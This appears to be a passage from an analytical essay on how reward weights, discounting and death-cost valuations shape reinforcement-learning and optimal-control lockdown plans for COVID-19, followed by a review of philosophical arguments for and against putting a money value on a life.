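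Aspri and colleagues find that the discount rate influences their model's results more than any other setting. At a rate of zero, the best plan is no lockdown, while at 5% it is an opening level of 77%. Discounting can favour lockdown if the deaths it prevents would come earlier than most of its costs. But an annual rate of 5% changes the relative weight of any two days in the 460-day period by at most about 6%. Lowering the death cost by 20% changed the plan much less than changing the discount rate did, and these two results are hard to reconcile if the rate is annual.

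The length of the simulation also affects how much each cost weighs, because costs after it ends are not counted. In the British study, the best plan without a penalty for deaths reduces the number of infectious people to about 5 per 100,000 by week 50, then lets it rise to 25 per 100,000 by week 100. That is more than at the start, but the total leaves out the infections that would follow. When Fu and colleagues ended the lockdown at week 50 instead, consumption rose at once, but the number of infectious people was 72 times as high by week 100. A simulation that stopped soon after week 50 would have included the rise in consumption but left out most of the harm from the additional infections.

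*A Macroeconomic SIR Model for COVID-19* (Bayraktar, Cohen and Nellis, 2020) ends its calculation when 60% of the population has recovered or a vaccine arrives. Deaths after that point don't count, although some people are still infectious. Reaching 60% sooner also ends the cost of lockdown sooner, which creates an incentive to let infections spread.

The same model assigns deaths different costs depending on their cause. A death from COVID-19 costs the person's lost earnings plus an extra amount, which Bayraktar and colleagues call "a measure of the planner's priorities". A death caused by lockdown, for example through its effect on mental health, costs only the lost earnings. The model assumes that people aged 65 and over earn nothing, so their deaths from lockdown cost nothing.

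Some rewards also include a penalty for changing measures, which favours steady plans. Suppose closing or reopening a city of one million people costs $5 million each time, on top of $1.80 per person for each day of closure. The penalty raises the cost of a one-week closure by 79%, from $12.6 million to $22.6 million, but adds only 4% to the cost of a 20-week closure. Such a penalty may reflect real disruption, but it also makes the program slower to close the city when cases rise and slower to reopen it when they fall. Aspri and colleagues instead require each level of restriction to last for a minimum time.

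Many programs also normalise the reward, which means rescaling it to make training more stable. Mai and colleagues subtract the running average from each weekly reward and divide the result by the running standard deviation. If the average and standard deviation are constant, this doesn't change the order of the policies, because the subtraction changes every policy's 52-week total by the same amount and dividing by a positive number preserves the order, as in the proof above.

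Some kinds of normalisation can change which plan is best. If runs can have different lengths, subtracting an average from each week's cost changes the comparison between short and long runs. Rescaling closure costs and death costs separately changes the ratio between them, which is the same as using a different list of costs. Capping large penalties makes a catastrophic week count no more than a bad one.

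The overall scale of the costs also matters for SAC, because SAC adds a bonus for varied actions. Multiplying the costs by ten without changing the bonus makes the bonus a tenth as large relative to the costs. Normalisation removes such differences in scale between cost lists, but researchers still have to choose how large the normalised reward should be relative to the bonus. Mai and colleagues tried multiplying the normalised reward by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 in their simplest environment, and then used 100 in all six environments.

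## Experiments that change the costs and retrain the optimiser

In theory, the best plan depends on the ratios between costs and can change abruptly when a ratio crosses a threshold. A few research groups have tested this by changing the costs, retraining their programs and comparing the plans. Gemignani and colleagues ran the most detailed of these experiments.

### Seven weights for one epidemic

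The simulator represents the first COVID-19 wave in Italy, with 60 million people, ten of them newly infected at the start. Every week for a year, the program chooses whether 0%, 25%, 50% or 75% of the population is told to isolate, and 70% of those people comply. It learns by double deep Q-learning, in which one network picks the action and another estimates its value. This makes the program less likely to overestimate the value of an action.

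The reward for each week is:

r = −Λ × indirect costs − (1 − Λ) × direct costs

The reward weights indirect costs (lost wages) by Λ and direct costs (hospital care and deaths) by 1 − Λ, where Λ is a number between 0 and 1 that the researchers choose. Dividing the reward by Λ doesn't change the best plan, so choosing Λ amounts to multiplying all health costs by (1 − Λ)/Λ. A dollar of health costs counts as much as 19 dollars of lost wages at Λ = 0.05 and 43 cents at Λ = 0.7.

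| Λ | Multiplier on health costs | Closure person-days per death | Learned plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 19 | 20,900 | Near-elimination |
| 0.2 | 4 | 4,400 | Suppression |
| 0.3 | 2.33 | 2,600 | Weaker suppression |
| 0.4 | 1.5 | 1,650 | Mitigation, hospitals briefly over capacity |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1,100 | Mitigation, hospitals overwhelmed in a second wave |
| 0.6 | 0.67 | 730 | Late, short lockdown after hospitals are overwhelmed |
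| 0.7 | 0.43 | 470 | Near-inaction |

At Λ = 0.05, the program waits more than ten weeks and then alternates long closures at the 75% level with short reopenings, and hardly anyone falls ill. At 0.2, it starts restrictions in week 15 with a strict lockdown of about a month and a half, then switches between the 25% and 50% levels for most of the year, and deaths decline steadily. At 0.3, the strict lockdown is shorter and some weeks have no restrictions at all, so deaths continue at a nearly constant rate through the second half of the year.

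At 0.4 the program lets hospitals fill up. It then jumps briefly to the 75% level, which doesn't quite stop them from overflowing, and afterwards stays mostly at 25% until enough people are immune. At 0.5 it relaxes restrictions while hospitals are still full, which causes a second wave. At 0.7 the outcome is little different from an epidemic without restrictions.

The plan changes most between 0.3 and 0.4. The multiplier falls by only 36%, but hospital demand rises from well below capacity to filling every bed. Gemignani and colleagues call this the "razor blade" effect. They show no plans for values in between, so the threshold could lie anywhere from 1,650 to 2,600 closure person-days per death.

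These person-day figures use a death cost of $98,000, which assumes a weekly wage. The published totals fit the $98,000 figure better than the $689,000 the printed formula gives. At Λ = 0.7, the model's transmission and death rates imply that at least 2.6% of the population dies. At $689,000 per death, that would cost about $18,000 per resident, but the paper's cost chart only goes up to $14,000.

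Even the highest weight therefore values a death at only about $1.9 million, far less than US agencies do. The resulting policy still nearly eliminates the disease because the simulated disease is so deadly. The rates in the paper imply that 5% to 7% of infected people die even when hospitals have room, compared with 1% in the lockdown model of Alvarez and colleagues. If only 1% died, the death cost would have to be several times higher to justify the same closures.

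### The cheapest plan was also the most expensive

Of the seven plans, the one for Λ = 0.05 had the lowest weighted cost and the highest unweighted cost, because the weighted cost counts only 5% of lost wages. Keeping 75% of people at home for 25 weeks costs about $11,700 per resident in wages but adds only $586 to the weighted cost. An epidemic that kills 5% of the population costs about $4,900 per resident, of which $4,700 counts toward the weighted cost. The program therefore picks the closures, although they cost more than twice as much in unweighted dollars.

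Weighted costs at different values of Λ are not comparable, because each value defines a different objective. The low weighted cost at 0.05 therefore does not show that this plan is better than the others. The plan may still be reasonable despite its high unweighted cost, since anyone who considers $98,000 too little for a death has good reason to multiply that figure.

The unweighted costs also provide a check on the training. At Λ = 0.5 both kinds of cost have the same weight, so the best plan for that value should have the lowest unweighted cost. Gemignani and colleagues report that plans with overwhelmed hospitals, including the one for 0.5, have an unweighted cost at least as high as that of the plan for 0.4. Either the plans for 0.4 and 0.5 are tied or the program failed to find the best plan for 0.5.

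### Effects of the costs and effects of training

Two learned plans can differ because the costs differ or because training went differently. For the Italian model, a good way to tell which is to compare the plans with a solution that involves no training. *Optimal social distancing in epidemic control* (Pisaneschi, Tarani and colleagues, 2024) had already solved almost the same problem this way, using optimal control. There, the government can isolate any share of people up to 70%, instead of choosing among four fixed levels.

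They found the same sequence of plans as Λ rises. The best plan switches from elimination to suppression at about 0.37, then to mitigation at about 0.46. The best mitigation plan keeps hospitals from being overwhelmed only between 0.46 and 0.49, where the multiplier falls from 1.17 to 1.04. Above 0.80, the best plan is to do nothing. The sequence and its sudden switches are therefore real effects of the costs.

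However, the learned plans switch strategies at the wrong values. At 0.2 and 0.3 the best plan is elimination, but the trained program only suppresses the epidemic. At 0.4 the best plan is suppression that stops the epidemic before hospitals fill, but the program lets them overflow. A reader who trusted the learned plans would greatly overestimate the death cost needed to make elimination the best plan in this model.

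Even at 0.05, where both methods keep infections very low, the best plan locks down early and can then lift all restrictions, while the program starts late and has to keep reimposing them. The program may start late because it cannot detect the epidemic early enough. Its network receives the number of infected people as a share of the population, and ten people out of 60 million is a share of 0.00000017, almost indistinguishable from zero. This seems likelier than Gemignani and colleagues' suggestion that reinforcement learning minimises the cost of each step rather than the total, because their program discounts future costs by only 1% a week, so those costs still affect its choices.

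Random variation in training is another problem. Gemignani and colleagues trained ten networks for each value of Λ, using different random seeds. At 0.6, the rewards still varied widely near the end of training, and the networks had learned noticeably different policies. The paper shows only the plan of the best-scoring network. That is sensible when searching for a good plan, because the simulator is deterministic and a high score can't be luck. But it doesn't show how many of the ten networks found a similar plan, so small differences between neighbouring values of Λ, such as 0.5 and 0.6, may come from training. The shaded bands around the paper's hospital and death curves show how each plan performs from 25 different starting numbers of infected people, not how much the trained networks differ.

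*Reward Engineering for Spatial Epidemic Simulations* (2025) shows how to separate the two effects. Its program controls one person trying to avoid infection, not a government. The study trains the program under five rewards, with several seeds each, and averages the results for each seed. It then tests whether the averages differ by more than chance would explain, correcting for multiple comparisons. The reward strongly affected how well the program learned to move away from infected people, but the program learned to comply with protective measures under all five.

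Ten seeds for each setting would be enough for such a test on the Italian plans. If Λ had no effect on deaths, the probability that all ten networks trained at Λ = 0.3 would lead to fewer deaths than all ten trained at 0.4 would be 1 in 184,756. With four seeds for each setting, the number Mai and colleagues used in their benchmark, it would be 1 in 70.

### Three prices for a year of healthy life

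Nguyen and Prokopenko ran a similar experiment in 2022, but changed the value of health instead of a weight on all health costs. They simulated 19 weeks of a Delta variant outbreak in an Australian town of 2,393 people, with infected people and their households isolating throughout. Each week, a program trained with PPO chooses what share of people practise social distancing, up to a maximum of 30%, 50% or 70%.

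The program maximises net health benefit, which is DALYs averted minus the cost of distancing divided by λ, the willingness-to-pay threshold. Nguyen and Prokopenko trained it with λ at $10,000, $50,000 and $100,000 for each of the three ceilings.

Every plan starts close to its ceiling and relaxes later. With a ceiling of 70%, distancing settles near 5% at the lowest λ and stays above 20% at the highest. With a ceiling of 30%, it settles at 10% at the lowest λ and just under 20% at the highest. At the lowest λ, the town with the lower ceiling ends up with more distancing, probably because its weaker early distancing leaves more infections to deal with.

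In this town, 5% distancing costs about $6,500 a week and 20% costs about $26,000. When λ is $10,000 per DALY, the 5% level has to avert 0.65 DALYs a week to justify its cost. When λ is $100,000, the 20% level has to avert only 0.26, so the program will select four times as much distancing for a smaller health benefit.

Plans trained with a higher λ also have a higher net health benefit, but much of this increase is arithmetic. Dividing the cost by a larger λ makes it smaller, so the net health benefit rises even if the plan stays exactly the same. Take a plan that averts 100 DALYs and costs $800,000:

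| λ per DALY | Cost / λ | Net health benefit |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 80 | 20 |
| $50,000 | 16 | 84 |
| $100,000 | 8 | 92 |

The benefit rises from 20 to 92 although nobody in the town is healthier. It then levels off, because the deduction for cost is already small once λ reaches $50,000. Nguyen and Prokopenko see the same pattern in their results and conclude that a medium λ with a medium ceiling achieves a benefit comparable to that of higher values. That conclusion needs other evidence, such as the net health benefit of all plans calculated with the same λ, or a separate comparison of costs and DALYs. The paper also makes the separate comparison, and it shows that plans trained with a lower λ cost less and avert fewer DALYs.

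Comparisons at a single λ do not have this problem. The learned plans did better than constant, random or no distancing in nearly all settings. The exceptions were the settings with a 30% ceiling and λ at $50,000 or $100,000, where staying at the ceiling throughout did equally well. At $10,000 the learned plans had a negative cumulative benefit for the first three or four weeks, because the costs came before the gains in health.

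Infection in this model is partly random, so distancing varies between simulated outbreaks. The paper's box plots show this variation, but not how much distancing would vary between programs trained from different seeds. The difference between 5% and more than 20% is in the direction expected from theory and appears at both ceilings, so λ is very probably the cause, though this is less certain for smaller differences.

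### What people still choose

Nguyen and Prokopenko write that their method "eliminates subjectivity in selecting feasible" interventions, though they later say only that it reduces subjectivity and "ideally removes" it. They mean that nobody tells the program to prefer a short, sharp lockdown, long-term distancing or herd immunity. This is true of the schedule, because the program could choose any level up to the ceiling in any week. It found gradual plans that a committee might not have considered.

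But according to the paper, policymakers or public health programmes set λ, and the program takes it as given. Raising λ from $10,000 to $100,000 quadrupled the distancing that remained at the end, so people with different views about the value of health would get different schedules from the same program. They would then disagree about λ rather than the schedule, which at least makes their disagreement visible as a number.

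Other choices in the reward are harder to notice. Nguyen and Prokopenko count a day of illness as a full day of healthy life lost, however mild the symptoms. They also don't discount future years of life, so the death of a young person counts for more than it would under the 3% rate common in health economics. Both choices favour distancing, as does the early, low estimate of what a lockdown costs.

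*On a Reinforcement Learning Methodology for Epidemic Control, with application to COVID-19* invites policymakers to change the reward to reflect their own priorities.

### Adding deaths to the reward

Khatami and Gopalappa (2022) call the reward "a subjective metric" in *Deep reinforcement learning framework for controlling infectious disease outbreaks*, and their results show how much it can matter. They trained a program to control an outbreak over 400 days by cutting contacts 0%, 25%, 50% or 75%. One version of the reward counts economic output and penalises each day that hospitals are over capacity. The other also subtracts a cost for each death.

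In the version with deaths, one death costs 10% of a normal day's output and a day of the strictest lockdown costs 60%, so a day of that lockdown costs as much as six deaths. The death counts in the paper imply that the simulated population is at most about 1.6 million, which would put the closure-to-death ratio at 200,000 person-days or less.

The table compares the best plans for a jurisdiction without travel to or from its neighbour.

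| | Deaths not in the reward | Deaths in the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Days at 75% | 0 | 282 |
| Days at 50% | 62 | 0 |
| Days at 25% | 46 | 0 |
| Output lost, in normal days | 34 | 169 |

Without the death cost, the program only slows the epidemic enough to keep hospitals within capacity. About 79% of people become infected, and restrictions end on day 209. With the death cost, the program keeps the strictest lockdown in place until the simulation ends, because no vaccine arrives. Deaths under this policy are given as zero in the text but 152 in the appendix.

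The extra 135 days of lost output count as much as about 1,350 deaths in this reward, so without discounting the stricter plan would have to prevent at least that many deaths to be worthwhile. But the program discounts by 5% a day, so a death 30 days from now counts only about a fifth as much as one today. The paper doesn't show how many people would have died under the milder plan, because it sets the death rate to zero when deaths are not in the reward. Setting the death rate to zero doesn't change how the disease spreads in the published equations, so the comparison of the two plans is still fair.

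The study is mainly about travel between two jurisdictions, but the death cost changed the plan far more than travel did. When 10% of people travel, the neighbour takes no measures and there is no death cost, the program uses 57 days of the strictest lockdown instead of a longer period of milder restrictions, and the loss of output stays at about 34 days. With a death cost, it imposes 299 days at the 75% level and 47 at 25%, and the loss of output rises to 189 days. Even so, 1,935 people die because infected travellers keep arriving.

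Khatami and Gopalappa trained each case from 100 random seeds and kept the best result, but some variation remains. With the death cost and no travel, the plan that starts on day 95 includes 50 days at the 25% level, the plan that starts on day 100 includes none, and the plan that starts on day 105 includes 65. The best number of days at this mild level is unlikely to fall to zero and rise again over such short delays, so either these plans have almost the same reward or training did not find the best ones. A change from 0 to 282 days at the strictest level is far too large to explain this way.

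The experiment compares only two death costs, one of which is zero, so it cannot show the death cost at which the plan changes. In a later version of the paper, Khatami and Gopalappa tested how the learned policy responds to different transmission rates, but did not vary the costs further.

### A claim that the weights do not matter

*Optimal Control of Pandemic Dynamics via Model Predictive Control* (Melhani, Grüne and colleagues, July 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about weights. It also models COVID-19 in Italy, starting from the situation on 1 January 2021. Model predictive control calculates the best plan for a limited number of days ahead, carries out the first day, and then recalculates from the new state of the epidemic. The method involves no training, so differences between seeds cannot affect the result.

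The controller in Melhani and colleagues' study imposes the strictest lockdown for about 45 days and then gradually reopens, while vaccinating 1% of susceptible people a day. They argue that this pattern is a structural property of the problem and not "an artifact of the particular weights". They point out that the same pattern appeared when they started with a tenth as many infections or five times as many, and when they changed how far ahead the controller plans. The total cost varied by less than 0.15% across planning periods of 7 to 70 days.

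These tests show that the pattern doesn't depend much on the starting point or the planning period. The weights were the same in every run, so the tests provide no evidence about their effect. The paper leaves systematically exploring different weights to future work.

The numbers in the paper also suggest that the weights matter a great deal. Melhani and colleagues describe the economy as the controller's top priority, because its weight is 8,000 and the weight on deaths is only 100. But the two weights apply to quantities on very different scales:

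economic cost per day = 8,000 × (strictness)²

death cost per day = 100 × (deaths that day)²

Strictness runs from 0 to 1, so the economic cost cannot exceed 8,000 a day. The model starts with about 350 deaths a day, which cost about 12 million. A day with nine deaths costs more than a day of the strictest lockdown. Over the 149 days, the economic cost is at most 1.2 million of the reported total of 179 million. Hospitals never exceed the level at which their penalty begins, and the remaining terms are tiny, so deaths make up more than 99% of the total.

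A controller with these weights will lock down as hard as it can while many people are dying. Starting with fewer infections makes little difference. With a tenth as many deaths, the first day's death cost would still be about 15 times the highest possible economic cost. The weight on deaths would have to be about 1,500 times smaller for the two costs to be equal on the first day of the main scenario.

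The pattern may well persist under moderate changes to the weights, because deaths make up so much of the total. The penalty for overcrowded hospitals could also favour an early lockdown even if deaths counted for less. But larger changes could produce a different plan, as they did in the other Italian model, where reducing the multiplier on health costs from 19 to 0.43 changed the plan from near-elimination to near-inaction.

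## Arguments for and against valuing a death in money

Whoever decides how much a death counts in the reward needs a reason for the figure, and the usual case for a money value has five premises:

1. Every decision about closures trades lives against other goods.
2. Anyone who makes these trades consistently puts a value on preventing a death, even without stating it.
3. People's own choices about small risks are a fair guide to that value.
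4. The value still applies in a pandemic.
5. It is right to add up gains and losses to different people.

If all five premises are true, each death can be counted in the reward as a fixed sum of money and added to the cost of closures. Critics need to refute only one premise, but which one they reject determines how they would change the reward.

### Trade-offs and implied values

Closures can involve a trade-off between deaths and economic costs, even though some policies do better than others on both. Some people deny the trade-off because an economy can hardly recover while a dangerous disease is spreading, a view that Page (2020), in *The ethics of social choices and the role of economists*, calls "deceptively appealing". Adler, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *How to Balance Lives and Livelihoods in a Pandemic*, simulated two years of repeated US lockdowns that began and ended when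 COVID-19 patients filled a set share of intensive-care beds. With a strict trigger, a very tight lockdown led to fewer deaths and lower economic costs than a moderate one. This rules out the moderate lockdown, but the most stringent policies still cost more than the most lenient and prevented more deaths, so choosing between those two involves a trade-off.

A decision about whether to spend money to save lives implies a value for a life. Conversable Economist's *The Origins of the Value of a Statistical Life Concept* (2014) describes an early calculation for the US Air Force, which had expected an ejection system to cost $80 million to design. If overruns and running costs were included and the system saved one to three lives a year, the decision to invest implied that a pilot's life was worth at least $1.17 million to $9.0 million.

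Placing inconsistent values on a life wastes lives or money. Suppose an authority accepts 50,000 closure person-days to save a life in one city but refuses 10,000 to save a life in another. It could save the same number of lives with 40,000 fewer closure person-days by reversing both decisions. According to The New Republic's *Your Money or Your Life*, widely publicised studies found that the cost of US regulations per life saved ranged from $100,000 or less to hundreds of millions of dollars.

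Heinzerling and Ackerman (2002), in *Pricing the Priceless*, question both the principle of valuing a death in money and the evidence used to support it. They reprint part of one widely cited table of costs per year of life saved, and note that the government had never proposed any of the pollution controls in it. Their deeper objection is that human life, like love, religion and democracy, can't be priced. They argue that valuing small risks instead of lives doesn't avoid this problem, because a millionth of an infinite value is still infinite.

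If a life had infinite value, a government would have to close everything for the slightest chance of saving one person. Viscusi (2023), in *The global COVID-19 mortality cost report card*, argues that societies have limited money and competing uses for it, so they place a finite value on reducing risk whether they say so or not.

One can object to valuing a death in money without claiming that a life has infinite value, because lives and closure days may have no common scale. Suppose a minister cannot say whether a plan that saves 2,000 more lives is better than one with 100 million fewer closure days. If the plans were equally good, removing one more closure day from the second would make it the better plan. If the minister still cannot say which is better, the plans are not equal, and neither is better than the other. A reward cannot represent this, because it gives every plan a number,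 and for any two numbers, either they are equal or one is larger.

The minister still has to choose, and the choice will imply a ratio between lives and closure days, but that ratio would be a result of the decision rather than a reason for it.

An authority can be consistent without giving every death the same value. Heinzerling and Ackerman compare a day of skiing, a day of construction work and drinking about 20 litres of water with arsenic at the old US limit. Each has a just under one in a million risk of death, yet most people think the government should deal with the water first, because nobody agreed to drink arsenic. An authority could also consistently treat the ten-thousandth death in a month as worse than the first. The consistency argument therefore supports using some exchange rate between money and deaths in each decision, but not the single fixed death cost in most cost lists.

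### What people pay for their own safety

The economist Thomas Schelling introduced the value of a statistical life (VSL). In *The Life You Save May Be Your Own*, Schelling (1968) observed that many people will send money to help a six-year-old girl who needs an operation to live until Christmas, but few will give when the lack of a sales tax lets hospitals deteriorate and causes a barely perceptible rise in deaths. Most closure decisions resemble the tax, since nobody knows whose life they will save.

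Schelling therefore asked about risks rather than particular lives. According to *The Cold-War Origins of the Value of Statistical Life* (Banzhaf, 2014), Schelling hoped this would avoid the moral problems of valuing life, but later policy debates made them worse.

Schelling's approach is attractive because it relies on the preferences of the people whose lives are at stake. Viscusi contrasts it with lost earnings, which courts often use to compensate a family after a wrongful death. Lost earnings leave out the loss to the person who died. The VSL is usually about ten times a worker's lifetime earnings.

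However, what people pay for safety also depends on how much money they have and what other jobs they can get. LPE Project's *The "Value of a Statistical Life"* points out that many "essential" workers in 2020 had little choice but to accept increasingly dangerous work for little or no extra pay. Researchers studying their wages would conclude that they put a low value on their lives. Hammitt (2020), in *Valuing mortality risk in the time of COVID-19*, cites wage studies from China that produced a substantially lower VSL when unemployment was high.

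Defenders can reply that researchers should correct a known bias by improving the estimate, either by leaving out wages from recessions or by raising the figure. Viscusi notes that government agencies generally apply a national average to everyone, so a poor resident's death counts as much as a rich resident's.

Using an average value of a statistical life (VSL) for everyone can harm the poorer people it is meant to protect. At a VSL of $10 million, removing a 1 in 10,000 risk of death is worth $1,000 per person, but a low-paid worker whose own VSL is $3 million would pay $300. If everyone has to pay $1,000 for the measure, this worker is $700 worse off by their own judgement, whereas they gain if richer people pay for it. Whether the average is fair to the poor therefore depends on who pays, which a total in dollars doesn't show.

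Heinzerling and Ackerman argue that wage studies and surveys measure only what people would give up for their own safety, although most people also care whether others live. Including that concern would raise the value of a statistical life (VSL), but by less than it might seem, because someone who cares about a neighbour's whole wellbeing also cares about the income the neighbour loses in a lockdown. The concern therefore raises both the value of preventing deaths and the cost of a lockdown.

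### From small risks to a pandemic

The philosopher John Broome rejects the step from small risks to deaths. Broome (1978), in *Trying to Value a Life*, starts from the compensation test, which approves a project if the people who gain can pay the people who lose enough that nobody ends up worse off. No sum can compensate a person for immediate death, since the dead have no use for money. Economists avoided this result by asking what each person would accept for a small extra risk, before anyone knew who would die. Broome's examples show where that leads:

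- A computer has put the names of the people a project will kill in a sealed box. While the box stays closed, small payments are enough and the project passes the test. If someone opened it, no payment would be enough.
- One project will kill a known person, and another will kill a thousand unknown people. The method prefers the second.
- People may ask for nothing to accept a risk of one in ten million. A country of 50 million could then kill five people at random and count their deaths as free.

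In all these cases the government knows that somebody will die and that this person would refuse any payment. It gets a low price only because the victims don't know who they are. Broome concludes that the test cannot judge any project that causes a death, because no amount of money is large enough to measure that loss, just as no number of roses could measure most other losses. He doesn't conclude that such projects are wrong, and he thinks it cannot be right for one death to outweigh everything else.

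Jones-Lee (1979) disputed this in the same journal, in *Trying to value a life*. Defenders can answer that everyone could accept in advance a policy that improves everyone's prospects. In the sealed-box case, the government takes advantage of ignorance that it could remove, whereas who dies in an epidemic depends on chance meetings that haven't happened yet. Broome thinks this difference doesn't matter, because particular people will still die.

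One of his examples does not apply to an epidemic reward with a fixed cost per death, because a thousand unknown deaths then cost a thousand times as much as one known death. The rest of the objection concerns the size of that cost, which comes from people who did not know whether they would be among the dead.

The money value of a death also depends on whether people are paying to avoid a risk or being paid to accept it. Viscusi acknowledges that the value of a statistical life (VSL) overstates what people would pay to escape certain death and understates what they would need to be paid to accept it. People can pay no more than they have, but they may refuse any sum offered in exchange for their life. Closing schools reduces risk and reopening them requires people to accept more, yet a reward function uses the same cost per death for both. The lecture *How to value a person’s life* describes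 money as a measuring rod that changes length, because money is worth less to people the more likely they are to die.

Hammitt calculates how quickly the VSL becomes inaccurate as risks grow. If the VSL rises in proportion to wealth and people get no benefit from leaving money behind, then:

willingness to pay = w × [1 − (1 + δ/s)^(−sV/w)]

Here w is a person's wealth, s the chance of surviving the year, V the VSL for a tiny risk and δ the risk removed. The table uses Hammitt's values of $60,000 for w, 0.99 for s and $10 million for V. The row for 7 in 1,000 applies his formula to the average risk if 2.2 million Americans had died, the number projected early on for an epidemic without controls.

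| Risk removed | Willingness to pay | Per death prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $992 | $9.9 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | $9,210 | $9.2 million |
| 7 in 1,000 | $41,200 | $5.9 million |
| 1 in 100 | $48,600 | $4.9 million |

The ordinary VSL is therefore nearly right for a risk of 1 in 1,000 but about double what it should be for a risk of 1 in 100. Even the reduced figures may be too high, since Hammitt finds it implausible that a household with $60,000 would spend $48,000 on safety for one year.

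He also notes that many single decisions, such as opening schools, change risks only slightly. That is a good reason to use the VSL for one decision, but a program makes 52 in a year. If its plan removes a 7 in 1,000 risk of death in small steps, and the reward counts each step at $10 million per death, the total is $70,000 per person, more than the household owns. *Physical distancing versus testing with self-isolation for controlling an emerging epidemic* corrects for this by lowering the value as the risk reduction grows. Adler (2020), in *What should we spend to save lives in a pandemic?*, found that using the uncorrected VSL can favour distancing policies that fail economists' test that the winners gain enough to be able to compensate the losers.

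Fear of a new disease may push the value up instead. Hammitt describes a survey in Taiwan during the 2003 SARS epidemic that gave a VSL of $3 million to $12 million. Two years earlier, a survey on fatal lung disease and lung cancer from air pollution gave $1.5 million to $2.2 million. He asks whether the higher estimate reflected considered judgement or panic.

People also tend to value protection more when they cannot control the risk. In another survey Hammitt cites, respondents weighted preventing a death on the underground 1.5 times as heavily as preventing one on the road. Other people often impose the risk of infection, which would support a higher death cost than estimates from wage studies. But a government also imposes closures on people who did not agree to them, so the same reasoning might support a higher cost for a closure day.

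### One death against many lost school days

Even if $14.1 million, the official US figure, is the right value for a death, it may be wrong to weigh a death against many small losses. At that value and the Pennsylvania closure prices, one death costs as much as 43,000 to 119,000 children each missing a day of school. If keeping schools open for a day gave 150,000 children a day of lessons and led to one more death, the reward would be higher with schools open. Yet it may be wrong to let someone die so that many children can each have one more day at school.

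**Full aggregation**, which utilitarians accept, adds up everyone's gains and losses, so enough small losses can outweigh any large one. One argument for it is that societies regularly accept a few deaths for small conveniences, for instance by allowing people to drive to the cinema.

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon argues in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) against adding up many people's small losses to outweigh one person's serious harm. In his example, a technician at a television station is trapped and suffering painful electric shocks, and rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match for millions of viewers. Scanlon argues that we should rescue him at once, however many people are watching, because a policy must be justifiable to each person individually and no single viewer has a complaint nearly as serious as the technician's. He does accept that the number of people affected can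 settle a choice between equally serious harms.

John Taurek goes further in *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977). He imagines a dose of a drug that could save either one person who needs all of it or five people who each need a fifth. Taurek would toss a coin to give all six an equal chance. Nobody suffers the sum of five deaths, he argues, so five deaths are not worse than one in the way that losing five objects is worse than losing one. Applied strictly, this view leaves no reason to prefer a plan with 500 deaths to one with 2,500 if different people would die under each. Taurek allows an exception for public rescue services, because their users might all agree in advance to a rule of saving the larger number. A health authority could well claim this exception.

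**Limited aggregation** lies between these positions. In *How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?* (2014), Alex Voorhoeve proposes adding up only the claims that are strong enough relative to the strongest competing claim. When a life is at stake, he asks whether a person could reasonably put their own claim before saving a stranger's life. They might be allowed to save their own leg instead, but not to avoid a headache. By this test, the loss of a single school day doesn't count against a death, however many children lose one.

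Adopting limited aggregation would require changing more than the numbers in a reward. Suppose a plan causes children to miss 100,000 school days in total. Under limited aggregation, the loss doesn't count if 100,000 children miss one day each, but it may count if 500 children miss 200 days each, because losing a year's education can affect a whole life. A reward that multiplies person-days by a price gives both cases the same penalty. To distinguish them, the simulator would have to record how many days each child misses over the whole run.

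An ordinary reward also cannot follow limited aggregation, under which whether a loss counts depends on what it is weighed against. Lost school days might count when the alternative is many mild illnesses but not when it is a death, whereas an ordinary reward gives each outcome the same score whatever the alternatives are. Critics see this dependence on the alternatives as a flaw in the theory, because it can also lead to a circular ranking of three options.

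The intuition against aggregation weakens when the death is only a risk spread over many people. If one extra death is expected in a city of a million, the average resident faces a risk of one in a million, worth about $14 at the official VSL. Many families would accept that risk for a day of school. If the whole risk falls on 10,000 frail residents, each faces a risk of 1 in 10,000, worth $1,410, and most of them have no child at school. Full aggregation gives the same answer in both cases, but that answer is much easier to justify to each resident when the risk is evenly spread. Broome's objection also applies again when it is certain that somebody will die.

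### Age and income

Suppose a government can afford only one of two equally expensive policies. The first prevents 100 deaths among 80-year-old retirees with average incomes. The second prevents 60 deaths among 40-year-old workers with half the average income. The next table is based on the official US values and the assumption that the value of safety rises in proportion to income.

| Method | Value of protecting retirees | Value of protecting workers | Preferred policy |
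|---|---|---|---|
| One VSL for everyone | $1,410 million | $846 million | Retirees |
| Value per life year | $477 million | $846 million | Workers |
| VSL adjusted for income | $1,410 million | $423 million | Retirees |
| Value per life year, adjusted for income | $477 million | $423 million | Retirees |

Using a single value of a statistical life (VSL) favours the retirees because more of them survive. Counting life years favours the workers, who have about 41 years left, compared with nine for the retirees. Adjusting for income then favours the retirees again, only because the workers are poor.

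People's own choices give limited support to valuing a death by the years of life lost. Of 26 surveys in a review that Hammitt cites, 14 found a lower VSL among older people, usually 20% to 35% lower at 70 than at 40. The other 12 found no significant difference or a higher value. The life-year method lowers the value by two thirds at age 80. A designer who uses it is mostly making a judgement about fairness rather than reporting what older people would pay.

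One such judgement is the **fair-innings argument**, which holds that everyone should have an equal chance of a life of reasonable length, and that years beyond it are a bonus. *Fair innings?* (Adler, Ferranna and colleagues, 2021) explains it with two patients, aged 20 and 70, who would each live ten more years with a drug. Counting life years values the two gains equally, but the fair-innings argument favours the 20-year-old, who has had much less life so far.

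Opponents of valuing deaths differently by age call it age discrimination. In March 2020, as Vanadia and Shaw recount, the Italian society of intensive-care doctors warned that hospitals might need an age limit for intensive care, and a protocol in Piedmont made being under 80 one of its criteria. The same month, the civil rights office of the US health department said that the law protects every life from "ruthless utilitarianism". According to the Cato Institute's *What Are 750,000 Senior COVID Deaths Worth?*, the moral dilemmas created by using different values for different ages are a main reason policymakers avoid the practice.

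Defenders reply that age differs from race or sex because everyone who lives long enough is first young and then old. A rule that always favours the young can therefore treat people equally over their whole lives. This argument works less well for people who are already old when the rule begins, because they never benefited from it when they were young. It also doesn't apply to quality-adjusted life years, which give less value to saving someone with a disability, since many people are disabled all their lives.

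Income adjustment is hard to defend when the choice is whom to save. Viscusi's estimates value each American death from COVID-19 at about $11.4 million and each Brazilian death at about $2 million. By the start of 2023, the United States had 17% of recorded deaths but 43% of the worldwide cost. Similar gaps can appear within a country. *The economic burden of COVID-19 premature mortality in Kuwait* values the average death at 4.4 million international dollars for Kuwaitis and 2.9 million for foreign residents.

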